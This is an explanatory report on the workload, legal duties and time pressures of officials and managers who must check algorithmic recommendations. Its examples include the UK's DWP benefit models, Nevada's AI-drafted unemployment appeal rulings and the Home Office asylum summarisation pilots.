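# Working conditions of officials and managers who must check algorithmic recommendations they do not understand

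## Who checks algorithmic recommendations, and what the job consists of

A decision support system is a computer system that gives recommendations to a person who makes the final decision. A recommendation here means any output the system shows that person, such as a score, ranking, category, proposed action or drafted text. The reviewer is the official or manager who must check a recommendation before it takes effect. Public offices use these systems in welfare, employment services, policing and asylum, and companies use them to choose job applicants, approve loans and plan shifts.

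Suppose a 52-year-old woman who has lost her warehouse job goes to a public employment office. Her counsellor opens her file and sees that software has put her in the category "low chance of work within six months", based on her age, schooling, work history and district. The category affects which training courses the office will pay for. At the end of a short meeting, much of it spent on forms, the counsellor must confirm the category or change it. Nobody has told him how much each fact counted. If she later complains that the office wrongly refused her a course, the decision will be in his name.

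Profiling means sorting people by a predicted outcome, such as how long they will stay unemployed. Opacity is the counsellor's inability to see how a person's category was chosen. It can arise because a supplier or the office itself withholds the method, because the calculation is too complex for even its builders to explain in a few sentences, or because the counsellor lacks training.

### Kinds of decision support and their reviewers

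The counsellor's category represents a range of probabilities. A model built from the records of past cases calculates a probability for each new case, and somebody in the organisation has chosen the cut-off points between "low", "medium" and "high". These scores are hard to check because a single case can neither confirm nor refute them. If the model gives a claimant a 70% risk of something and it does not happen, the estimate may still have been right.

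Rule-based prioritising ranks cases by conditions that people wrote in advance. An office might move a claim to the top of the pile if the declared rent is above a certain sum and the address has changed twice in a year. A reviewer who has the rules can test whether they fit the case, but many reviewers see only the order of the pile. Robotic process automation, which is software that carries out clerical steps, also follows fixed rules.

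Language models, which generate text from patterns in very large bodies of writing, have added a third kind of output: file summaries, meeting notes, and drafts of letters or decisions. A draft has no number attached and often reads well even when it is wrong, so the reviewer has to compare it with the source documents.

One workplace may use several of these systems at once. British police forces use robotic process automation to enter data from crime reports into databases, and AI to triage non-emergency calls, take notes and produce transcripts, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026).

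The reviewers in public offices are mostly caseworkers, officials who handle individual cases in fields such as welfare, employment, asylum or child protection. Some work for contractors. In companies, the reviewers are recruiters who receive ranked lists of applicants, loan officers, insurance claims handlers, and line managers who receive scores for their staff.

### Officials who were already short of time

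Most of these public offices were overloaded before this software arrived. The political scientist Michael Lipsky described them in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public face to face. Demand for their services exceeds what they can supply, and Lipsky argued that adding capacity does not solve this, because better service attracts more demand. Workers therefore ration their services by letting people wait, shortening interviews, sorting clients into types and focusing their effort where it seems most likely to succeed. In practice, these habits become the policy that citizens experience, even when they differ from the statute.

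Officials can ration in this way because they have discretion, the room that rules leave them to judge a case on its merits. No legislature can remove it altogether. *Digital Discretion* (Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, 2022) draws on Lipsky to argue that officials need discretion because no set of rules is wholly schematic, and on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin to add that rules may contradict each other.

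In Lipsky's account, busy officials already do their own sorting and ration their time. A category on a screen gives them that sorting ready-made, so they have a practical reason to welcome it and rely on it. Checking the category also takes up time they are already rationing. Officials who skim the check may be doing what they have always done with tasks that do not fit into the day.

### From the counter to the screen

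In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis gave the standard account of how computers changed this work, dividing the change into three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, the official meets the citizen and judges the case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official still handles the case, but through a computer that prescribes the questions, holds the data and increasingly proposes the answer. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software decides routine cases by itself, and the remaining staff design the system, supervise it, or handle the public's questions and complaints. Their examples included Dutch student grants, where the office's work shifted over some decades from judging applications to maintaining software.

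On this account, discretion moves to the people who program the system. A programmer who decides how the software treats a gap in work history decides it for every applicant, and the caseworker who later meets one of them has no part in that choice. Zouridis and colleagues returned to the subject in 2020 and, according to Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, suggested that wider automation could end discretion in decision-making.

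Reviewers work at the middle stage, where the software has done much of the assessment but the decision is still formally theirs. Their remaining discretion lies largely in the override, a decision to depart from the recommendation.

Other researchers doubt that the movement is so smooth or goes only one way. Petersen and colleagues studied social work in 2020 and called automation there a myth, because the rules conflict, the cases are complex and caseworkers reach decisions together in ways that can't be coded. Busch found that technology did not unduly influence officials' discretion in a Norwegian court, because institutional factors such as the social complexity of the cases moderated its use.

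Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen studied Trelleborg, a Swedish town of about 45,000 people and the first municipality in the country to automate decisions on social assistance. They concluded that digitalisation had a positive effect on how civil servants used their discretion. The finding deserves some caution because most of their local interviewees had introduced the model or ran it. They interviewed two politicians, three managers and two caseworkers in the town, and spoke to no applicants.

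### The steps of a review

A full review has six steps: reading the recommendation, checking its inputs, forming one's own view, accepting or overriding the recommendation, recording reasons, and answering for the result. Few reviewers follow the steps this neatly, but each step can fail separately, and a failure at one is hard to repair at the next.

A counsellor reading the recommendation has to know what it means. "Low chance of work" might refer to any job or only to a permanent one, within six months or within two years. It might compare the woman with all jobseekers or with those in her district. A counsellor who does not know this cannot say whether the category is wrong.

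The official next checks the inputs. The system may have an old address, lack a certificate or list a job that the previous counsellor entered under the wrong code. Officials with no technical training can contribute most at this step, because they can ask the person in front of them. But they need to see the inputs, and some systems display only the result.

The reviewer then forms his own view from the file and the conversation. The main hazard at this step is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A counsellor who has read "low chance" before meeting a jobseeker may take her account of a bad back as confirmation and pay less attention to her forklift licence.

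Accepting or overriding recommendations is the visible part of the job and the easiest to count, so the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers leave unchanged, is a popular measure. It is ambiguous by itself, because a rate of 98% could result from reviewers carefully checking an excellent system or from reviewers approving a poor system's recommendations without examining them.

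When officials record their reasons, a supervisor, a court or the claimant can examine their judgement. If an office asks for reasons only after an override, officials must write a paragraph to reject a recommendation they could accept with one click.

As the last step, the reviewer may have to explain the decision, sometimes months later, to the person concerned, a manager, an auditor or a judge. Having followed the system can then give the reviewer reputational cover, meaning protection from blame. An official who overrode it and turned out to be wrong takes the blame alone.

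A meaningful review, a term with legal weight in Europe, is a check by a person who has the authority, information, competence and time to change the outcome. According to *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, a review is not meaningful if there is automation bias or a lack of interpretability (roughly, the system is opaque). The reviewer may not be to blame for either problem. The counsellor in the example has the authority and probably the competence, but he is short of information and time, which only his employer can supply.

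### Buying time and spending it

Employers install decision support largely to save time, and they seldom hide this motive, but the duty to check takes time. In 2018, Busch and Henriksen reviewed 44 articles on digital technology and officials' discretion, and Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen reproduce part of their list of purposes. For the problem "Discretion is costly and inefficient", the list includes faster decisions and the empowerment of unqualified officials, which is supposed to reduce costs. That second purpose is hard to reconcile with a duty to check, because an office that uses software so that less qualified people can handle cases relies on those same people to notice when the software is wrong.

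In a hypothetical office, a caseworker needs thirty minutes to read a file and five to read a language model's summary of it. If comparing the summary with the file takes another twenty, the office saves five minutes per case. If managers have planned on saving twenty-five, the caseworker has to make up the other twenty, and the comparison is the easiest step to skip because nobody notices the omission until a case goes wrong.

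Managers often do plan on such gains. According to the National Audit Office, the public spending auditor, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) serves around 23 million people and faces rising demand while the government expects it to become more productive (*DWP's approach to innovation*, October 2026). Ministers have spoken of £45 billion a year in productivity savings from digitisation across the public sector. In *Rewiring the state* (2026), MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee list that "supposed" saving under hype and warn that such projections confuse and demoralise civil servants.

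### A live test at the Department for Work and Pensions

In November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a model on one of the largest checking operations in British government. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 19 November 2026) reported that the model identifies claims for review and that the department says staff will make all decisions. Researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

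Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age. In a Targeted Case Review, officials check whether a claimant is receiving the right amount. A case at risk of being incorrect may involve overpayment, underpayment or fraud, according to the advice organisation Welfare Benefits Unit (*Targeted Case Review*). Claimants have to produce documents, and one man told the campaign group Big Brother Watch that officials' demands for evidence had put him under serious stress (*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*). *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) is the first empirical study of the scheme and draws on interviews with 22 claimants.

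On the other side of the desk is a large and fairly new workforce. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) gives a target of 5,930 full-time-equivalent agents by March 2025, partly civil servants and partly employees of the outsourcing company TP, formerly Teleperformance. By that date the agents had completed about 1.15 million reviews and found something wrong in 21% of them. The share fell as the operation grew:

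| Financial year | Reviews completed | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 24,180 | 32% |
| 2023–24 | 202,130 | 24% |
| 2024–25 | 923,630 | 20% |

The department had expected 24% in the last of those years, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). In total, about 900,000 reviews found no error. A model is probably attractive because better selection would spare agents and claimants some of these reviews. Each remaining review could take as long as before.

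Official statements about how the department selects claims need close reading. In December 2024 the minister Andrew Western told Parliament that "algorithm driven risk scoring" played no part (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024). Big Brother Watch maintains that automation does help to select people. They could both be right, because simple rules can automate selection without scoring anyone. In October 2026, a month before the news of the test, another minister, Lilian Greenwood, was asked about referrals for investigation. She replied that the department does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). DWP does not consider Universal Credit claim reviews to be fraud investigations, so her answer does not rule out a model that picks claims for review, though a reader could easily have taken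 it to mean that no such model was planned.

The department has an older model that scores requests for advances, which are early payments to new Universal Credit claimants, and sends the high-risk ones to an employee who approves or declines them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) describes an unusual safeguard in which the employee receives no risk rating and does not know that the model sent the case. The department also mixes in control cases. This design removes the first step of the review so that the employee forms a view from the evidence alone, which protects against automation bias more directly than a warning in a training course could. However, the employee cannot ask why the model flagged the case and look there first.

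The department approves some advance requests automatically. Employees see the flagged requests, the control cases and those that other fraud checks pick out. They can therefore clear an honest claimant who was wrongly flagged, but they see a fraudulent request that no filter has flagged only if it happens to fall into the control sample.

DWP also judges the model by their decisions. It counts a flagged request as a correct referral when an employee then refuses it, and by its own figures the model is about three times as effective at finding risk as the control sample. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter to MPs in which the department's top official put the result at around 7,000 refused requests over three years, worth less than £5 million. Figures like these are reliable only if employees judge each request for themselves. If the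 agents in the new test know which claims the model chose and look harder for errors in those, the model will seem more accurate than it is.

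## What the law requires of the person who checks

European rules on checking come mainly from two bodies of law. Data protection law, in the EU and the UK alike, treats a decision differently when a person has taken a real part in it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets conditions for human oversight of AI systems in sensitive fields. British officials must also follow much older rules of public law. Taken together, these rules mean that a reviewer must be able to:

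- understand what the system can do, where it fails and roughly how it reaches a result;
- interpret each recommendation correctly;
- stay alert to automation bias;
- weigh the facts behind the recommendation, and look for missing ones where that is reasonable;
- change or reject the recommendation on his or her own authority;
- do so in every case, before the decision takes effect.

Nearly all the legal duties behind this list fall on employers and suppliers. They do not specify how many cases a reviewer may have to handle in a day.

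### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. Refusing a social benefit is one example. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

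Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so its safeguards no longer apply once a person takes a real part in the decision. Organisations therefore have a legal reason to have someone review the score before a decision is made, and to describe that person's role generously. In 2017 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities required the person's involvement to be meaningful, so a decision still falls under Article 22 if the reviewer approves every score.

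The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. It did not grant or refuse loans itself, so it was unclear whether it had made a decision. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. Otherwise, the lender would have made the decision without knowing how the score was calculated, and the agency, which did know, would not have owed the applicant an explanation under these rules.

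The case concerned two separate companies, but the reasoning may apply more widely. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the city's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that do the preparatory work for a decision. If counsellors in an employment office confirm almost every "low chance of work" category without further checks, a jobseeker who loses a training course could argue that the software made the decision. The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and the acceptance rate alone would not be enough to decide the claim. The office would need records of how its counsellors reached their decisions.

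The organisation can be fined if it gets this wrong. In October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed.

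### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Articles 14 and 26 apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, staff management, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and asylum.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A designer can help by showing the evidence before the score, but a counsellor's alertness at the end of a long day depends much more on working conditions in the office.

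Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The support requirement is the best legal basis for arguing that officials must have enough time to check, because an official with far too many cases arguably lacks the necessary support. However, the article also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, and an employer could reply that this freedom covers caseloads.

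Article 4 covers staff competence and applies to AI systems generally, not only high-risk ones. It originally required employers to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this requirement in July 2026. Employers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee "any specific level" of it in any individual. Lawmakers cited the burden on smaller firms. A reviewer can still ask for training, but Article 4 no longer sets a level it must reach.

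The same regulation left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone and postponed their application:

| Duty | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Article 4, in its weaker form | 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for uses such as recruitment, credit and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in use | 2 August 2030 |

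The duties for recruitment, credit and benefits systems were originally due to apply in August 2026. If a private company's system is already in use by December 2027, the duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. A firm that installs a tool for ranking applicants in 2027 and leaves its design alone may never have to meet Article 26 for it. Public offices have to comply by 2030 whether or not the design changes. In the meantime, the European Commission has to write guidelines on applying Article 26, a task added by the 2026 regulation. The guidelines would be a good place to explain what support means for a person with a daily quota.

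### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK has moved away from the EU's general ban on solely automated significant decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D, fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may let a machine take significant decisions alone if they tell the person about the decision, allow representations, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

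In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO lets employers who use recruitment software choose between consistent human involvement and full automation with safeguards. An employer that finds proper checks too slow can therefore lawfully drop them and have staff look only at cases where somebody objects.

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, sets demanding standards for employers that keep their reviewers. A reviewer should have the discretion and authority to alter the decision, understand the system's logic and risks, and consider the data behind the result. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count either. In the ICO's example of a sufficient check, an HR manager looks at the records from a clocking-in system before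 deciding to warn an employee about lateness.

The organisation has to ensure that the involvement is real, but the draft also tells "the human involved" to apply the criteria every time. Two of those criteria are suitable training and the authority to change the outcome. Caseworkers can't give themselves either one and can only report when it is missing.

In 2019 the ICO wrote that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). The criteria in the 2026 draft contain nothing equivalent. In 2019 the ICO also wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have assessed its output. A reviewer who could be penalised for overriding the system and flagged for routinely agreeing with it might reasonably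 worry about both.

These rules are still unsettled. In November 2026 the ICO described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), and it plans to follow the guidance with a statutory code of practice. Its draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A minister can make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that declare whether a particular arrangement counts as meaningful human involvement. Ministers could use this power to set minimum conditions for a check or to approve a very light one.

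The 2025 Act sets a light test for the intelligence services. A decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. On that wording, a decision might not count as entirely automated if someone could press a button to reject it, even if nobody ever did.

The definition also leaves it uncertain whether selecting a claim for review is itself a significant decision. The Department for Work and Pensions says that staff will make all decisions in its test of a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review. But an agent who receives a selected claim checks the claim rather than the model's selection of it. Selection does not change what a claimant is entitled to, though it does lead to demands for documents.

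### Why an official may not surrender discretion

Under the new UK articles, claimants have fewer rights when a decision has meaningful human involvement. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the Article 22C safeguards do not cover such decisions, even if AI materially influences the outcome. Huq looks to public law, the rules by which courts control public authorities, and in particular to the duty to inquire named after the 1976 Tameside case.

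That case arose from a minister's order to a council about its grammar schools. The House of Lords held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *AI in local decision making*, applies this duty to councils that use AI. A council that cannot explain where its key inputs came from, or whether they were relevant and of good quality, may struggle to defend its decision. The duty could require the employment counsellor to ask about a certificate missing from the file. It probably does not require him to reconstruct the model, because courts leave authorities considerable room to decide how much to inquire.

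A second rule forbids officials from surrendering their discretion. If Parliament has told an official to decide, the official may not automatically adopt somebody else's answer. In the *Lavender* case of 1970, a judge quashed a planning decision because the housing minister had in effect let the agriculture minister decide it. The same objection applies to an official who treats an algorithm's score as final.

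An office can also break this rule through the design of a form. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, gives the example of a decision-maker who has the power to choose among several outcomes but sets up a yes-or-no process based on an algorithm's recommendation. That process unlawfully restricts, or "fetters", the decision-maker's discretion. Suppose the counsellor may legally offer a shorter course or a trial period, but the screen lets him only confirm or reject the software's proposal. However carefully he reviews the proposal, he cannot use the full power the law gave him until the office changes the screen.

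These rules require thought about the individual case more directly than data protection law does, but they bind only public bodies, and somebody has to go to court to enforce them, which seldom happens. AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to combat the code* (2025) notes that people in the UK have brought very few court cases against automated decisions in the past decade, although automation is common in government.

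### New Zealand's decision to do without a reviewer

New Zealand's Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Act 2026 lets the Ministry of Social Development approve an automated system to "make any decision, exercise any power, comply with any obligation" under specified provisions, "with appropriate safeguards". The quoted wording does not require an official to look at a case before the decision takes effect. 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026), which quotes this power, reports that, according to the ministry, the changes would not involve generative AI such as ChatGPT.

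The government defends automation by pointing to the volume of decisions. The minister, Louise Upston, said that the ministry makes millions of decisions a year, "many of them straightforward" (National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency*). This argument has some merit. If officials would approve simple cases without reading them anyway, openly automating those cases spares them from signing approvals that mean little, and could free their time for harder cases.

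The protection then depends on the safeguards. One is the Automated Decision-Making Standard, which the ministry reviewed and updated on 7 May 2026, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026). Parliament passed the bill under urgency three weeks later. *Digital welfare dystopia reloading in New Zealand with new robo law*, by the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech, objects that the bill had no select committee hearings or public submissions. The power covers far more than simple cases, so the ministry's later choices will matter more than the minister's example. If the ministry fully automates a decision, the claimant may be the first person to notice a mistake.

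EU countries could pass a similar law, since Article 22 allows automated decisions that national law authorises. The law would have to include suitable measures to protect the people affected.

### What the rules leave to the individual

The table compares the main rules on the points that matter most to the person at the desk.

| Rule | Who must comply | Time and workload | Protection for a reviewer who overrides |
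|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | The organisation responsible for the data | No provision | No provision |
| AI Act Article 4 | Providers and deployers | No provision | No provision |
| AI Act Article 14 | Providers | No provision | The system must allow an override |
| AI Act Article 26 | Deployers | "Necessary support", undefined | The reviewer must have authority |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | The organisation responsible for the data | No provision | No provision |
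| ICO draft guidance | The organisation responsible for the data | A check in every case, with no minimum time | The reviewer must have authority |
| UK public law | The public authority | Reasonable inquiry | No specific provision |
| New Zealand's central power | The ministry | No prior check required | No reviewer required |

The rules on time mostly cover when a check happens and let the employer decide how long it takes. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on human review under UK law, says a review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent". An employer could keep reviews timely by making reviewers work faster.

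The authority to override a score also gives an official limited protection, because she may still have to explain each override to a manager who tracks how often she accepts the system's recommendations. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. That could help a reviewer who reports that her employer provides no training, but it would not cover one whose manager thinks she disagrees too often.

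Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations can do something similar to their own staff by requiring a reviewer to sign every case. The signature does not transfer the organisation's legal duties to the employee, but it puts the reviewer's name on the file, and a manager looking for the cause of a mistake is likely to start there.

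## How long a check takes and what that does to workload

Employers tend to set the length of a check indirectly, by deciding how much time the software should save. Two public bodies have given enough figures to test such a decision. Nevada's unemployment agency uses a language model to draft rulings on appeals, and the UK's Home Office tried two tools on asylum cases.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

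A person in Nevada who disagrees with a decision on unemployment benefits can appeal to the state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation. An official called a referee holds a hearing, takes evidence from all sides and issues a written decision within 30 days. The pandemic overwhelmed this procedure, and in 2023 more than 40,000 appeals were waiting. The department had a limited number of referees who knew the law well enough to hear them.

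Nevada officials approved a contract with Google in August 2024. Under the new procedure, the referee still holds the hearing. A language model then compares the transcript and documents with state law and earlier appeals, and drafts a ruling for the referee to check and sign. If the referee disagrees, the referee revises the draft and the department investigates the discrepancy, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*.

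The department's IT administrator, Carl Stanfield, said in mid-2024 that a referee needed three hours on average to review a hearing and write the decision, while the model could issue a ruling within five minutes. He called the saving "pretty phenomenal" in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. His comparison left out the time a referee would need to check the model's ruling. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, whose lawyers represent claimants, told Gizmodo that the department would get its savings only if the review was "very cursory".

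Stanfield said in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (May 2025) that the model took two minutes and the referee could spend another three to five looking for errors. He thought this was enough because referees had attended the hearing and knew what to look for. Having attended does help with testimony, since a referee who remembers a witness changing her story will notice if the draft leaves it out, but it helps much less with a wrongly cited statute. Five minutes is also too short to reread the record. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute and read at perhaps 240, so the transcript of a one-hour hearing takes nearly 40 minutes to read, and Stanfield said hearings could last up to five hours.

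In March 2026 a department spokesperson said the check takes 10 to 30 minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

| Date of the department's account | Decision by hand | Draft by the model | Referee's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 3 hours on average | Within 5 minutes | No figure |
| May 2025 | 15 minutes to a day | 2 minutes | 3–5 minutes |
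| March 2026 | 10 minutes to several hours | 5 minutes | 10–30 minutes |

The estimated time for the check had at least tripled in ten months. One possible reason is that when the department's staff ran old appeals through the tool, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents. The director, Christopher Sewell, said both faults had been fixed, but that teaching the tool to make accurate rulings was taking "a lot longer than we thought".

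The contract required 90% of rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers, and the department wanted the true rate to be a bit higher. It is hard to say how good 90% is without knowing how often referees would find each other's decisions correct. But since up to one draft in ten may be wrong and nobody knows beforehand which one, the referee has to check every draft properly.

### Benefits announced before the launch

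*Transforming Public Service*, the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's 2025 entry for an award from the national association of state chief information officers, presents the project as already successful. It reports a decision turnaround "reduced by up to 75%" and "significantly improved" consistency and equity, but gives neither the number of cases nor the method.

Ten months after Stanfield described the tool as part of the normal procedure, the department was still testing it on old appeals and planned to start using it within weeks. Disappointing accuracy had delayed the launch. The benefits in the award entry are therefore very unlikely to come from regular use, and may reflect trial runs. By March 2026 the department had also dropped a separate AI project for invoices because it did not deliver the promised benefits.

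Stanfield told Route Fifty that the tool had made the process four times faster, a 75% cut in time. That would reduce the three-hour average to 45 minutes per decision, nine times as long as the five minutes he mentioned in the same interview. He also said that the department had "pretty much caught up" with its backlog, but most of the reduction came before the software. Sewell had told Gizmodo in September 2024, months before the tool was due to launch, that the backlog had already fallen from more than 40,000 appeals to fewer than 5,000.

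The department had begun using the tool by September 2026, according to Nevada Current's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). State senator Dina Neal said no one had reviewed cases where the tool had failed or where automation bias may have occurred. Senator Edgar Flores said lawmakers had heard of people who tried to speak to a person during an appeal and could not, though his account does not establish that the tool was the cause. The department does not appear to have published checking times or error rates since the launch.

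### The arithmetic of a checked case

The figures can be put into a simple formula. Let r be the minutes a referee spends checking a draft, w the minutes the same case would take by hand, and s the share of drafts that the referee rejects and redoes from the beginning. The average staff time per case is then:

r + s·w

The model's running time does not count, because the referee can do something else meanwhile. With the department's three-hour average (w = 180), its longest check (r = 30) and one draft in ten redone (s = 0.1), a case takes 30 + 18 = 48 minutes. The table gives this and other results in minutes, all with s = 0.1.

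| Kind of case | By hand (w) | Check (r) | Staff time with the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average case, long check | 180 | 30 | 48 | −132 |
| Day-long case, long check | 480 | 30 | 78 | −402 |
| Simple case, long check | 20 | 30 | 32 | +12 |
| Simple case, short check | 20 | 10 | 12 | −8 |

The tool could save referees a lot of time on long cases, even if they check thoroughly. It saves time only when r < (1 − s)·w, where r is the time a check takes, s is the share of drafts redone, and w is the time the case takes by hand. With a 30-minute check and one draft in ten redone, the case must take more than about 33 minutes by hand. A simple case has a shorter record and probably gets a shorter check, but the saving is then only a few minutes. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, similarly wrote in *Wrong answers, faster*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Nevada Independent,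 that the gain on simpler cases "shrinks to almost nothing".

The formula gives only a rough estimate. A referee can often correct a wrong citation without rewriting the decision, in which case 48 minutes is too high. The estimate is too low if the model fails mostly on long cases, which take longest to redo. Suppose half the appeals take 20 minutes by hand and half take 340, so that the average is still 180. If all the bad drafts are among the long cases, one long case in five needs redoing, and the average rises from 48 minutes to 64.

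The hearing takes as long as before. If it lasts an hour, the referee's total time per appeal falls from 240 minutes to 108, a cut of 55%, compared with a 73% cut in writing time alone.

In an eight-hour day, a referee could finish 96 cases at five minutes each, 10 at 48 minutes each, or two or three by hand. Nobody is likely to ask a referee for 96 decisions a day, but a target of 30 could look generous by comparison. That target would leave 16 minutes per case, and redoing one draft in ten already takes an average of 18 minutes per case. Even with no time spent on checks, the referee could meet the target only by not redoing some of the drafts that needed it.

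Missed errors make the time figures look better, because s counts the drafts a referee rejects, not the drafts that are wrong. Imagine two offices where ten drafts in every hundred are wrong. Referees in the first office spend 30 minutes on each check, find all ten wrong drafts and redo them, averaging 48 minutes per case. Referees in the second spend five minutes on each check, and find and redo only two. They average 8.6 minutes per case, and the office issues eight wrong decisions. On a chart of cases per day, the second office would look more than five times as productive.

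The office may never have to revisit those eight errors either. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that if a referee adopts a fabricated fact from the model's output, a court may be unable to overturn the decision, because Nevada's district courts cannot substitute their own judgement for the referee's on questions of fact.

### The Home Office's asylum pilots

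Nevada's figures are officials' estimates, but the UK's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, compared caseworkers who used its tools with caseworkers who did not. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two pilots run between May and December 2024. Asylum Case Summarisation uses a language model to summarise applicants' interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in the applicant's country.

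| | Summarising tool | Policy search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Two phases of eight weeks, May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |

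Summaries saved 23 minutes, or 32% of the time spent reviewing transcripts, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The search tool saved caseworkers around 12 minutes before the interview and 25 when they wrote the decision.

These comparisons are better evidence than an administrator's estimate, but caseworkers reported their own times. The Home Office chose the units because they were available and does not report assigning them at random, so the people with the tool may have been faster to begin with. Managers' quality checks on a sample of decisions came out about the same with and without the tools, but the evaluation does not give the sample size.

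The most serious problem with the published saving of 23 minutes is that technical specialists reviewed every summary for accuracy before the caseworkers started, and the saving does not include the specialists' time. The specialists removed the 9% of summaries they found inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The summaries that caseworkers did receive therefore excluded the known failures.

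Out of 100 summaries, 91 reach a caseworker and save 23 minutes each, or 2,093 minutes in total. Specialists have to check all 100, so the saving is roughly 21 minutes per check. If a specialist takes longer than that on average to compare a summary with a 50-page transcript, the Home Office loses time overall, even though every caseworker with a summary saves some.

If the department dropped the specialists' review, caseworkers would have to find the bad summaries themselves. Even with the cleaned set, 23% of users were not fully confident in the information, though this is weak evidence because it apparently represents six of the 26 people who answered the survey. Some caseworkers also said that they saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript a statement came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple. That is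 a poor trade-off if caseworkers are supposed to check the summaries, since a page number would let them look at one page instead of searching through 50.

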